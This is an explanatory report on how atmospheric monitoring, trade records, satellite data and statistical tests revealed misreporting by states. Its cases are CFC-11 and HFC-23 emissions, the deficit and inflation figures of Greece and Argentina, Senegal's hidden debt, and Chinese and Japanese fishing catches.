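The global budget showed that emissions had risen, but not where. Matt Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues used measurements from two stations closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. As they explained in Dialogue Earth, they estimated from these measurements that emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, with the increase mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

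Air measurements could reveal illegal CFC-11 production because the gas has almost no natural source and legal production had ended, so the researchers did not have to separate illegal emissions from those of wetlands or licensed factories. They still had to allow for leaks from old foam, but those change slowly and could not easily produce a sudden rise in two provinces. Both monitoring stations were also downwind and had been running before the increase began.

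The same factories might have escaped notice elsewhere. Rigby told Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse with distance from the source. Gosan mainly picks up emissions from eastern China, and large parts of the world, especially in the Global South, have no suitable station nearby. According to NOAA, the US agency that hosts the Montreal Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment, researchers identified the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions. The rest may have come from places out of range of any station, or may partly reflect errors in the global estimate.

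### What the factories admitted

In July 2018, two months after the atmospheric findings appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published *Blowing It* (2018), which blamed China's foam industry. EIA's investigators had spoken to 21 foam producers, and 18 said they used CFC-11 in 70–100% of their production, according to Down To Earth. EIA reported that the 18 companies were spread over ten provinces and that their executives described the practice as common throughout the industry.

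UPI (2018) reported that owners and operators told the investigators they knew CFC-11 was illegal and used it because it was cheap. They also said it made better foam. EIA did not choose the companies at random, and a supplier may exaggerate how common its own offence is. But laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples that some of the companies provided, according to EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*. The interviews and the air measurements also support each other, since the owners and operators explained what the gas was for and the measurements showed that the problem was far larger than a few factories.

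EIA reported that the Chinese government investigated and found illegal production and use, and that the plastics industry association launched a campaign against illegal blowing agents. Worldwide emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, which was roughly the level of 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China also fell. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, though the measurements cannot separate the effect of closing factories from the effect of deterring their customers.

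The measurements also did not show how much CFC-11 the illegal plants had made, because most of the gas in a new foam panel is not emitted for years. Estimates of how much the unreported production had added to the CFC-11 stored in foam and other products by the start of 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. Some of that gas will leak out for decades, and scientists will have to allow for it when they look for new violations.

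### HFC-23 and the missing 10,000 tonnes

A second discrepancy, which has lasted much longer, involves HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. It forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Without controls, a plant generates 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Making HCFC-22 as a raw material is legal, but the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires states to destroy the HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". This obligation began in 2020, or later for states that ratified later.

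The reports were about right from 1995 to 2014. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) found that measured emissions in those years differed from those expected from reports by only 700 tonnes a year on average, give or take 1,000. In 2010 and 2011, plants in developing countries destroyed nearly 10,000 tonnes a year under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that credited such projects and verified their results.

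China and India announced ambitious new controls on HFC-23 in 2015. Reported destruction of the gas then rose by more than 15,000 tonnes a year, which should have cut emissions sharply, but emissions rose to a peak of about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019. Emissions have since declined, but in 2023 they were still five times the amount reported for 2021, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam et al., 2024).

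The most recent figures are from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), a group of experts that advises the Protocol's members. States reported that their plants generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and released 1,003 tonnes. Atmospheric measurements indicate that total emissions were 14,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000. The panel estimated that other known industrial sources and uses release 500 to 2,500 tonnes, which leaves about 10,000 tonnes unexplained. If this gas came from the reporting plants, they released almost half of what they generated rather than the 4% they reported.

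Montzka and colleagues' 2025 report leaves open whether plants destroyed less than reported or emissions from some other source grew after 2014. The first explanation seems more likely, because an unknown source would have had to appear just as reported destruction rose. The advisory panel has searched for one and found nothing large enough. But plants must have destroyed a good deal of the gas, because from 2015 to 2019 the gap averaged about 4,000 tonnes a year less than the destruction that developing countries reported.

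Regional measurements for 2023 locate only part of the excess:

| HFC-23 emissions in 2023, tonnes | Measured | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| World | 14,200 ± 700 | 959 |
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | under 1 (all of Japan) |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States | no estimate | 44 |

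The measured figures come from Montzka and colleagues' 2025 report, and the reported figures come from the advisory panel. The reported figures cover only by-product from certain chemical plants, while the measurements include every source, so the two should not match exactly. This difference in scope can be large. Russia and the United States together reported about 1,000 tonnes for 2022 to the UNFCCC, which asks for emissions from all uses. But the difference in scope cannot explain the figure for eastern China, which accounts for about 40% of the global gap. A station in Guangzhou, in southern China, gave a consistent estimate for 2021–2022. The Protocol's scientists estimated China's share of the gap at 18% to 55% for 2015 to 2022, according to IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute.

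Most of the remaining gap has not been traced to a location. The five countries in the last row have had no published estimate based on air measurements since 2019, so outsiders cannot confirm India's report of zero emissions. But these countries account for only about 7% of the HFC-23 generation that states reported in 2023, or some 1,700 tonnes. If that figure is right, releasing all of it would not account for the gap. Much of the missing gas may come from parts of China that measurements at Gosan do not cover. A state may also generate more than it reports, since the generation figures are themselves self-reported.

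The Protocol's members have responded mainly by asking for more information. *Decision XXXVII/2* (2025), adopted by the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, invited states to examine their own emissions and describe how they calculate them. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the Protocol's administrative office.

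### Who deceived whom

Soviet whaling officials knew the true catches and reported false figures abroad. In the CFC-11 case, Chinese officials may not have known the truth. Private companies made and used the gas illegally, and they had strong reasons to hide it from Chinese inspectors. If they succeeded, the officials believed their false report of no production, and only the companies were guilty of concealment as this report uses the term.

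The government had little to gain from a cheaper blowing agent and could blame the companies once the story was out. Exposure therefore did it little harm, which may help explain why it acted quickly. The public evidence does not establish how much Beijing knew beforehand, or whether local officials tolerated the illegal production. Eighteen companies admitted the practice to strangers, so a determined inspector could surely have discovered it. Chinese authorities had also closed some illegal production facilities over the previous several years, The Conversation (2019) reported.

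A government can less plausibly claim ignorance about HFC-23. China reported emissions from 23 facilities in 2024, few enough for a government to inspect. Properly run incinerators destroy 99.9% of the gas at little cost, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Still, a plant can save money by switching its incinerator off between inspections, and the ministry may then pass on the plant's figures in good faith. That defence becomes less convincing each year, because scientists have been publishing the gap between reported and measured emissions since 2018. A ministry that keeps reporting about 900 tonnes without explaining the measurements may not be lying itself, but it has had ample warning that someone is supplying false figures.

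When companies hide production from their own government, a treaty's threat to punish the state can only encourage it to inspect them more closely. In the earlier model, a higher penalty for concealment makes honesty the better choice, but a government cannot report production it does not know about. Questions from foreign reviewers will not help much either, because deceived officials will sincerely give wrong answers. Outside measurements are more useful because a government can use them to decide where to look.

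### When outside measurement can expose a false report

Outside monitoring can detect a hidden activity only if the activity releases something that travels beyond the site and lasts long enough to reach an instrument the state does not control. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades, so even a station in Hawaii could detect the change in its concentration, but locating the source required stations much closer to it.

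Scientists must also know what they would measure if everyone were honest. A ban on all production makes this easier than a limit, because any new production is then a violation. If China had been allowed to make 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, higher emissions might only have meant that legal factories were leaking more. Years of earlier readings also help. Scientists relying on a station built after the cheating began might have mistaken the higher level for normal.

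The method can detect a violation only if it is large compared with the method's error. The increase in CFC-11 emissions was 13,000 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 5,000, so an increase of 2,000 tonnes a year would not have been detectable in the global estimate. Several small producers in different countries could each stay below the detectable amount.

Finally, it must be hard for a violator to hide the trace while continuing the violation. A company that makes CFC-11 can do this by sealing its pipes and selling the gas inside foam, where most of it will stay for years. A plant that generates HFC-23 cannot do this if it gets rid of the gas cheaply, by venting it. It can keep the gas out of the air by storing it, burning it or using it as a raw material, but each of these stops the emissions that the treaty is meant to prevent.

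## Falsified economic statistics in Greece and Argentina

Inspectors cannot check a budget deficit with physical evidence like the air samples that can expose a hidden chemical plant. Economic statistics usually come from the government whose performance they describe, and that government may want to use them to help it borrow. Greece understated its deficit for years, Argentina understated its inflation, and Senegal left more than $11 billion out of its public debt. Outsiders sometimes had good evidence earlier, but the fullest corrections came after elections brought in new governments.

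### How Greece's deficit grew

Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their annual budget deficit below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Greece had to meet this limit before it joined the euro in 2001. Each government reports its deficit and debt twice a year to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office.

A new conservative government took office in March 2004 and immediately ordered an audit of the public finances, as the Greek Ministry of Economy and Finance (2005) recounts. Eurostat then re-examined the figures back to 1997. It raised the deficit by an average of 2.1% of GDP and found it above 3% in every year to 2003, according to European Sources Online's *Greece warned on false euro data*, which means Greece had qualified for the euro on false figures.

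The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)1* (2010) records that the problem recurred five years later, when Greek officials sent Eurostat one set of figures on 2 October 2009 and a different set on 21 October. The Socialists won an election between those dates.

| Greek deficit for the year | Earlier figure, % of GDP | Later figures, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 (November 2004) |
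| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 (September 2004) |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 7.7 (October 2009) |
| 2009 | 3.7 (forecast) | 12.5 (October 2009), 13.6 (April 2010), 15.4 (November 2010) |

Falsification explains only part of the increase for 2009, because the 3.7% was a forecast made in April, before much of the year's recession and election spending. However, officials reported the 5% deficit for 2008 after that year had ended. The Commission's investigation found "deliberate misreporting" in 2009, according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010). The Financial Times' *Greece condemned for falsifying data* adds that political pressure had obstructed the collection of accurate statistics.

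### The accounting devices

Greek officials mostly left costs out or recorded them in the wrong place. According to EU Monitor, the 2004 revision added under-recorded military purchases and interest payments and reduced an overstated social security surplus. Military spending and social security came up again in the 2010 investigation, along with unpaid hospital bills. If the accounts count only cash payments, the deficit looks smaller than it is until hospitals pay for the medicines they have already received.

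The best-known device was a set of currency swaps that Greece arranged with Goldman Sachs in 2001. Suppose a government owes dollars worth €110 million at the market exchange rate. It agrees with a bank to swap this debt into euros at an invented rate, so that its books show only €100 million. The bank has in effect lent the government the other €10 million, which it recovers with interest through later payments under the swap, but the government does not record this loan as debt. In April 2010, an EU official said the Greek swaps were still "not in the numbers yet" (ForexLive, 2010). When Eurostat counted them that November, they added about €5.4 billion to Greece's debt for 2009.

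Greece also kept the deficits and debts of several loss-making public companies out of the government's accounts by classifying them as businesses. Under EU rules, a public company that covers less than half of its costs from sales normally counts as part of the government. The November 2010 revision moved a group of such companies, including railways, into the government's accounts.

### What Eurostat could inspect

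Eurostat publicly expressed reservations about Greek data five times between 2004 and the end of 2009. But its staff worked mainly from the tables that governments sent, much as reviewers do under the Paris Agreement. They could visit a national statistics office to discuss its methods, though the rules limited those visits to "purely statistical" matters. They had no general right to inspect the accounts of a hospital or a defence ministry.

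As early as December 2004, the Commission found faults in Greece's reporting, in Eurostat's own work and in the reporting system as a whole, according to its press release (European Commission 2004). It asked for stronger powers for Eurostat, but the following year governments, whose own accounts Eurostat would also examine, agreed only to a weaker version.

After the second Greek scandal, EU governments gave way and adopted a regulation in July 2010 that let Eurostat see the detailed accounts of central, regional and local government and of social security bodies when it found a serious risk of misreporting. Since 2011, they have also been able to jointly fine a euro member up to 0.2% of GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt. They fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 over health spending that the region of Valencia had left out, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over misreported accounts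 in Salzburg. Spain's fine was about 1% of the maximum, though Spain's misreporting was far smaller than Greece's.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In August 2010 Greece appointed Andreas Georgiou, an economist who had worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to lead ELSTAT, its newly independent statistics agency. That November he sent Eurostat the revised figures, including the 15.4% deficit, and Eurostat accepted them without reservation. In September 2011 prosecutors in Athens opened a criminal investigation into him.

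Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, describes two lines of prosecution. Prosecutors accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit, which his opponents blamed for deeper austerity. Judges cleared him of this for a third time in 2019. Prosecutors also accused him of breach of duty for sending the figures without asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. The European code of practice for statisticians gives the head of an agency sole responsibility for such decisions, so that deficit figures are not decided by vote.

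Three judges unanimously acquitted Georgiou of breach of duty in December 2016. A second court retried him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence, which the Greek Supreme Court upheld in June 2018, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021). He also lost a civil case for "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements if they damage someone's reputation. The court ordered him to pay damages and publish much of the ruling as an apology.

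In March 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Andreas Georgiou a fair trial, and in May the Greek Supreme Court annulled the slander ruling against him, as Amstat News (2023) reported. The Supreme Court agreed to reopen his breach-of-duty case in 2025 and annulled the conviction in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) also describes the decision as an acquittal that ended his prosecution.

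Xafa, a former member of the IMF's executive board, argues that politicians in both main parties wanted someone to blame for austerity. Whatever the motive, the prosecutions gave every Greek statistician a reason to leave a similar correction to a successor. In the earlier model, the exposure cost, d, falls on the state. Here a large part of it fell on one official for doing his job, and an eventual acquittal does not restore the fifteen years he lost.

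### Argentina's price index

Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. She had resisted pressure from Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, to reveal which shops her staff visited. The law kept those names secret because an official who knew them could press the shops to hold their prices down. Official inflation soon fell well below what shoppers and private economists observed.

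Low inflation figures were politically useful to Argentina's government and saved it money. It had issued bonds whose value rose with the official price index, so understating inflation by ten percentage points cut what it owed on them by roughly a tenth each year.

The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the index without INDEC's help. From October 2007 his software recorded prices every day from the website of a large supermarket. To turn such prices into an inflation rate, a researcher follows each product over time and weights it by its share of household spending. Suppose food makes up half of a basket, drinks 30% and cleaning products 20%, and their prices rise by 30%, 20% and 10% in a year. Inflation is then

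0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 23%

If the official rate for the same goods is 9%, somebody has to explain the other 14 points.

Supermarket websites leave out rents and most services, so a gap between online and official inflation might reflect the choice of goods. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Cavallo therefore made the same comparison in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and found that online prices tracked official inflation well up to March 2011. In Argentina, online inflation was nearly three times the official rate. The results from the other four countries suggest that the method is unlikely to explain Argentina's gap. Estimates from some Argentine provinces, which still collected their own prices, were also far above INDEC's.

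The government punished people who published other estimates. In 2011 Moreno fined several consultancies 500,000 pesos each (more than $120,000 at the time) under a law against misleading consumers. Bevacqua, by then an independent forecaster, was among those he fined. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began publishing an average of the private estimates without naming the firms. Cavallo was harder to silence because he was working in the United States. The courts later overturned fines, and in 2024 an Argentine court gave Moreno a suspended prison sentence for interfering with INDEC.

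The IMF requires its members to supply accurate data. In February 2013 it censured Argentina for failing to do so, the first such censure of any country. Argentina introduced a new national price index a year later, which showed prices rising by 3.7% in January 2014 alone, but private estimates of inflation soon exceeded the official figures again. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, almost a year after President Mauricio Macri took office and put the statistics agency, INDEC, under new management.

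After its 2001 default, Argentina gave creditors securities that paid out whenever economic growth passed a set threshold, so exaggerating growth increased what it owed them. Early estimates put growth for 2013 at about 4.9%, enough to trigger a payment. In March 2014 INDEC changed the base year for its calculations and reported 3%, just below the threshold, and Argentina paid nothing.

Investors sued Argentina in London, and in 2023 the High Court ordered it to pay about €1.3 billion. Argentina had exhausted its appeals by late 2024. The dispute was about how the contract dealt with a change of base year, so the judgment does not establish which growth figure was true. It does show that changing a statistical method can be expensive when a contract depends on the result.

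### Digits and night-time lights

Cavallo could collect prices because shops publish them. When there is no outside figure to compare with the official one, researchers can check the official data for signs that it was made up.

One test relies on Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that range from small to very large, such as populations or company accounts, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The expected share that begins with the digit d is

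share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. Suppose a ministry reports 200 figures:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 60.2 | 35.2 | 25.0 | 19.4 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Reported | 40 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 13 |

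For each digit, a researcher squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The results add up to about 19.8. If the figures followed Benford's law, chance would produce a total above 15.5 only one time in twenty, so this set deserves a closer look.

Bernhard Rauch, Max Göttsche and colleagues tested the figures that the 27 EU states had reported to Eurostat for 1999 to 2009 against Benford's law. In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), they found that Greece's figures deviated from it more than those of any other euro member. The result is encouraging, but they published it after the scandal had already drawn attention to Greece.

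The test also misses simple kinds of cheating. If officials reduce every figure by a tenth, as in the earlier coal example, the first digits still follow Benford's law. If they omit a loan, the remaining figures look as natural as before.

A second method compares reported growth with night-time light recorded by satellites. Richer places generally use more light, and a government cannot edit a foreign satellite's readings. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compares the two for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. If, for example, a 10% increase in light usually accompanies GDP growth of 3% in democracies, but autocracies with the same increase report growth of about 4%, the autocracies may be exaggerating by a third. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%.

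Martínez tested many other explanations for the gap between autocracies' reported growth and their lights at night, such as growth that produces less light because it comes from mines instead of suburbs, and found that they did not account for it. The gap was also concentrated in parts of GDP that depend on government information and that others can't easily verify, like the income that Danish taxpayers alone reported. It was absent while countries were poor enough to qualify for cheap development loans, when a high GDP could cost them money. This pattern is hard to explain without manipulation, but it is an average across many countries, and a single country's lights may change for other reasons, such as a city replacing its street lamps.

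### False alarms

Even a good test flags some honest governments. Applying the Benford test separately to 27 states for each of 11 years means running 297 tests. If every state had reported honestly, about 15 of those tests would still fail at a one-in-twenty error rate, and one state would still rank as the most suspicious.

The problem gets worse when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 governments out of 100 falsify their figures, and a test catches 6 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. Of the 10 or 11 governments flagged, 4 or 5 are honest. Honest figures can also break Benford's law when they fall in a narrow range, such as deficits between 2% and 4% of GDP.

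An anomaly is therefore a reason to investigate, but proof has to come from other evidence. In Greece, it came from the accounts of ministries, hospitals and public companies. Cavallo's price index is stronger evidence than a digit test because it measures almost the same thing as the official figure, but it could not show who at INDEC had changed the numbers or how. None of these methods would have helped much in detecting the loans that Senegal left out of its accounts.

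### Senegal's undisclosed debt

Bassirou Diomaye Faye became president of Senegal in April 2024, and his government announced that September that its predecessor had understated the deficit and the debt. The national Court of Auditors confirmed this in February 2025. It put the debt at the end of 2023 at almost 100% of GDP, compared with the 74% the previous government had reported. Some of the missing debt consisted of bank loans that had bypassed the treasury's normal procedures. Macky Sall, the former president, has denied wrongdoing.

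The IMF had approved a $1.8 billion programme for Senegal in 2023 and was reviewing its finances regularly, but did not find the loans. It froze the programme after the disclosure. It later estimated the undisclosed debt at more than $11 billion and total debt at 132% of GDP at the end of 2024, according to the Reuters report *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026). The IMF has rejected blame for missing the debt and pointed to failures by the Senegalese state, Ka reported in *Dette cachée* (2026).

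After a long standoff, Senegal and the IMF reached a preliminary agreement on 1 September 2026 for a new three-year programme worth $2.2 billion. The agreement requires Senegal to seek relief from its creditors. Senegal also needs a waiver for the misreporting, because the IMF can demand early repayment of money it lent on the basis of false data. A week later, the IMF's executive board had not yet decided on the deal, according to Africa Confidential's *Faye's IMF gamble hits a debt-treatment wall* (2026).

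Senegal then asked the G20 group of large economies to organise talks with bondholders over $5 billion, although its finance minister avoids the word "restructuring" (Ncube, 2026, *Senegal Debt Plan Avoids the Word Restructuring*). By late October, Senegal's debt stood at 128.6% of GDP and the agency Moody's rated it Caa2, far below investment grade (Diarra, 2026, *Senegal Debt Crisis and IMF Talks Explained*).

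### What outsiders could withhold

| | What outsiders could withhold | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2004 | Standing in the EU | Threatened legal action but left euro membership alone |
| Greece, 2009–2010 | Market access, then rescue loans | Investors raised interest rates; lenders demanded accurate data |
| Argentina | Standing in the IMF | The IMF censured it after six years |
| Senegal | IMF loans and market access | The IMF froze its programme; borrowing costs rose |

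None of these threats prevented the falsification. In 2004 the Commission warned Greece of legal action but said the country would keep the euro, according to European Sources Online's *Greece given legal warning for gross under-reporting of deficit* (2004). The penalty for concealment, s, was therefore small, and Greek officials misreported again within five years.

The IMF had even less leverage over Argentina, which had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and had been largely shut out of foreign bond markets since its default. The censure may have hastened the introduction of the 2014 index, but INDEC was restored only under a new government.

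Loans and market access gave outsiders far more power over Greece in 2010 and over Senegal, but they are an awkward way to deter false reporting. Investors charge a government more when they learn that its debt is high, whether it confesses or gets caught, so much of what it stands to lose comes from the debt becoming known rather than from being punished for lying. The threat of losing market access can even encourage a government to hide its debt.

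A government that hides debt may be out of office by the time the debt is discovered. Suppose concealment has an 80% chance of eventually being discovered, but only a quarter of discoveries happen while the same leaders are in power. If those leaders care only about their own time in office, the effective detection probability is 20%. With an exposure cost of 50, borne whether they report the debt or are caught, the additional penalty needed to deter concealment rises from 12.5 at 80% to 200 at 20%.

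A new government can blame its predecessor for false figures, so admitting the truth does it less political harm and may even help it. This helps explain why so much misreporting came to light after elections. New leaders also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, so outside confirmation from Eurostat or a court of auditors matters. In Senegal, the government that revealed the hidden debt was the one that lost IMF funding. Lenders could hardly keep paying out on the basis of false accounts, but the loss may deter other finance ministers from disclosing loans their predecessors hid.

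## Fishing catches checked by satellites and trade records

Governments report their fishing catches to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles the only global catch statistics but cannot audit the reports. Catches can be checked independently because fish come from a particular stretch of sea, travel on a ship and usually end up with a buyer. Researchers have checked the reports at each of these points and found a great deal of under-reporting and, off the coast of China, large over-reporting.

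### China's inflated catches

China's reported catch grew from 2.5 million tonnes in 1970 to about 15 million in the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of the world total. Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* describes how Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly, of the University of British Columbia, tested the figures with a statistical model. They divided the ocean into about 176,000 cells and estimated how depth, surface temperature and plant growth affect the catch in each. The model gave reasonable results for most of the world but predicted much smaller catches off China than the government reported. For 1999, it predicted 5.5 million tonnes, compared with the reported 10.1 million, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*.

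The model alone cannot be used to distinguish a false report from an unusually productive sea. *The Marine Fisheries of China* (Watson, Pang and Pauly, 2001) provides other evidence. Fishing effort in Chinese waters grew two- to sixfold from the early 1980s, and each boat should have caught less as more boats competed for the same fish. Official figures showed almost no change in the catch per unit of effort, but records from a group of trawlers in the southern city of Dongguan show that their catch per kilowatt of engine power fell by more than half between 1986 and 1998. Two employees of the regional fisheries authority concluded that catches in the South China Sea were over-reported by 30–40%. Their estimate supports the model's finding of over-reporting but is well below the near-doubling the model implies for Chinese waters as a whole.

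Officials had a motive similar to the one behind China's false air pollution data, but here they gained by reporting high numbers, because their promotions depended partly on production. In Daishan, a coastal county, villages competed from 1985 to 1999 for the title of "Ten Thousand Tonnes Village", and townships competed to have the most such villages. Watson and colleagues think that officials at each level of government added a little to the figures they passed on. If a village, township, county and province each added 5%, a true catch of 100 tonnes would appear in the national statistics as about 122. Newsweek (2002) quoted someone who handled the figures as saying that his office often phoned local agencies to ask whether their numbers were real, and that the agencies said yes, "but we have no proof".

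The central government responded with a "zero growth" policy, which said catches should not rise above their 1998 level. The reported total then stopped growing, at 14.97 million tonnes in 1998, 14.98 million in 1999 and 14.78 million in 2000. Watson and colleagues considered these flat totals as fanciful as the earlier growth, but they supported the policy because it gave local officials less reason to exaggerate.

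China's figures were large enough to distort the world total. When Watson and Pauly replaced them with their own estimates, the global catch showed a decline since 1988 instead of holding steady. Richard Grainger, who ran FAO's fisheries data unit, told Science News that the "alleged discrepancies" mattered mainly for China's own coastal fisheries. He was in China at the time, working with the authorities on better statistics.

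Chinese ships fishing far from home seem to have under-reported their catch. UBC News' *Nations negotiate fishing in Arctic high seas* (2016) cites an estimate by Pauly and colleagues that these ships may have caught as much as 4.6 million tonnes a year from 2000 to 2011, when China reported 368,000. A large catch at home could win a county official promotion, but a large catch in another country's waters was more likely to bring complaints. A reviewer who assumes that a state always errs in one direction could therefore miss over-reporting at home or under-reporting abroad.

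### Estimating catches that governments leave out

Pauly and Zeller (2016), in *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, instead estimated the catches missing from each country's statistics. Their main rule was never to leave an entry blank for a fishery that exists, because someone will later read the blank as zero. If a coast has 50 small boats and similar boats elsewhere catch 4 tonnes a year, 200 tonnes is a better entry than a blank. Where direct data were lacking, they also used indirect evidence, such as how much fish local people ate or how much fuel the boats burned.

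Daniel Pauly and Dirk Zeller concluded in 2016 that the world catch peaked at 130 million tonnes in 1996, compared with the 86 million that governments reported. They found that it then fell by 1.22 million tonnes a year, about three times as fast as in the official figures.

Most of this gap is not evidence of concealment. Many governments barely measure subsistence or recreational fishing. FAO's figures also exclude by definition the fish that crews throw back, which averaged 10.3 million tonnes a year from 2000 to 2010. Part of the gap therefore comes from counting different things, as it does with managed forests in emissions inventories.

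FAO agreed that catch statistics should improve but had "technical reservations" about the trends, according to Nature News' *Independent study tallies 'true catch' of global fishing* (2016). Pauly and a reviewer of the paper also disagreed about the margin of error. Pauly argued that it should be narrow because the estimates for different countries were independent and their errors would cancel out. The reviewer insisted on a method that gave much wider ranges, which Pauly called "absurdly large".

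The reviewer's caution seems reasonable. Errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. The method adds missing catches to the official figures, so a shared tendency to guess high would raise every country's total. The method also does little to correct exaggerated reports like China's. Scientists linked to FAO defended its statistics in a later exchange, and Pauly and Zeller objected to their argument that the figures were "the best they can possibly be". Both sides accept that countries catch more fish than they report, but how much more, and how fast the catch is falling, is less certain.

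### Tuna at the auction

Trade records can give a more direct measure of a single fishery. Southern bluefin tuna live in the southern oceans, but most of the catch is eaten as sashimi in Japan, and much of it passes through wholesale auctions that record their sales.

Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed catch limits in 1985 and set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) in 1993. The limits began to restrict Japan's fleet in 1989, and suspicions of unreported catches soon followed. Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, recount that in December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 tuna ships, 40 of them Japanese, in an area Japan had closed to fishing. The commission's scientists then accepted that the true catch was a major uncertainty, but the subject was too sensitive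 for them to agree on any figure for the unreported part.

In 2005 Australia presented an analysis of Japanese auction data, which suggested that the markets had sold far more tuna than the officially reported catches could have supplied. Australia and Japan agreed to an independent review, which took place in 2006.

The reviewers had to estimate Japan's catch from auction sales. Suppose auctions record 10,000 tonnes in a year. Of this, 1,000 tonnes was counted twice because it passed through two markets, and 3,000 came from foreign ships and Australian tuna farms, which leaves 6,000 from Japanese ships. Some tuna also goes straight to buyers such as supermarket chains. If the auctions handle 75% of the Japanese catch, the full catch is 8,000 tonnes, and if they handle 60%, it is 10,000. If Japan reported 6,000, the unreported catch is either 2,000 or 4,000 tonnes, depending on the auctions'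 share, which nobody knows exactly. Traders can also keep tuna frozen for years, so one year's sales may include fish caught in earlier years.

The reviewers could not settle every such question, so they gave two sets of estimates. In both, unreported tuna catches totalled about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005, and from 1990 onwards they exceeded everything Japan reported. For 1984 to 1988, when the limits did not yet restrict the fleet, the gap was 7% in one set and slightly negative in the other. This timing strongly suggests that the quotas gave crews a reason to cheat, although Polacheck and Davies warn that the early figures are especially sensitive to the assumed share of direct sales.

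Nobody established exactly which ships caught the tuna. The commission's scientists assumed that Japanese ships took a significant proportion, but observers who sailed on those ships found no sign of it. Catch rates in the logbooks were slightly higher than those the observers recorded, and ships without observers reported about the same rates as ships with them.

Crews may have caught the extra tuna at times and in places that observers did not cover. The official season included at most 36% of the days on which Japan's registered ships could have fished. Bluefin and bigeye tuna are hard to tell apart once frozen and gutted, so crews could also record bluefin as bigeye, much as Soviet whalers renamed protected whales. After 1989 the fleet reported a steep increase in fishing in part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan had never formally closed. This fishing was extensive enough to account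 for much, and perhaps all, of the missing catch.

Japan admitted to a small part of the total. In CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* (2006), the Japanese government reported that its fleet had exceeded its 2005 quota of 6,065 tonnes by 1,790 tonnes. The government gave each ship its own quota and introduced tags for individual fish. It also accepted a cut in its national quota to 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006). The commission ordered a parallel review of possible over-catches at Australian tuna farms.

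The market review remained confidential. The CCSBT secretariat later recommended leaving the estimates out of a table of global catches and adding a note that catches "may have been substantially under-reported over the past 10-20 years". Confidentiality limits the harm a state suffers from exposure, which may have made it easier for Japan to agree to the review and the cut. But it also prevented outside scientists from checking the calculation, and anyone who used the table without reading the note would have relied on false totals.

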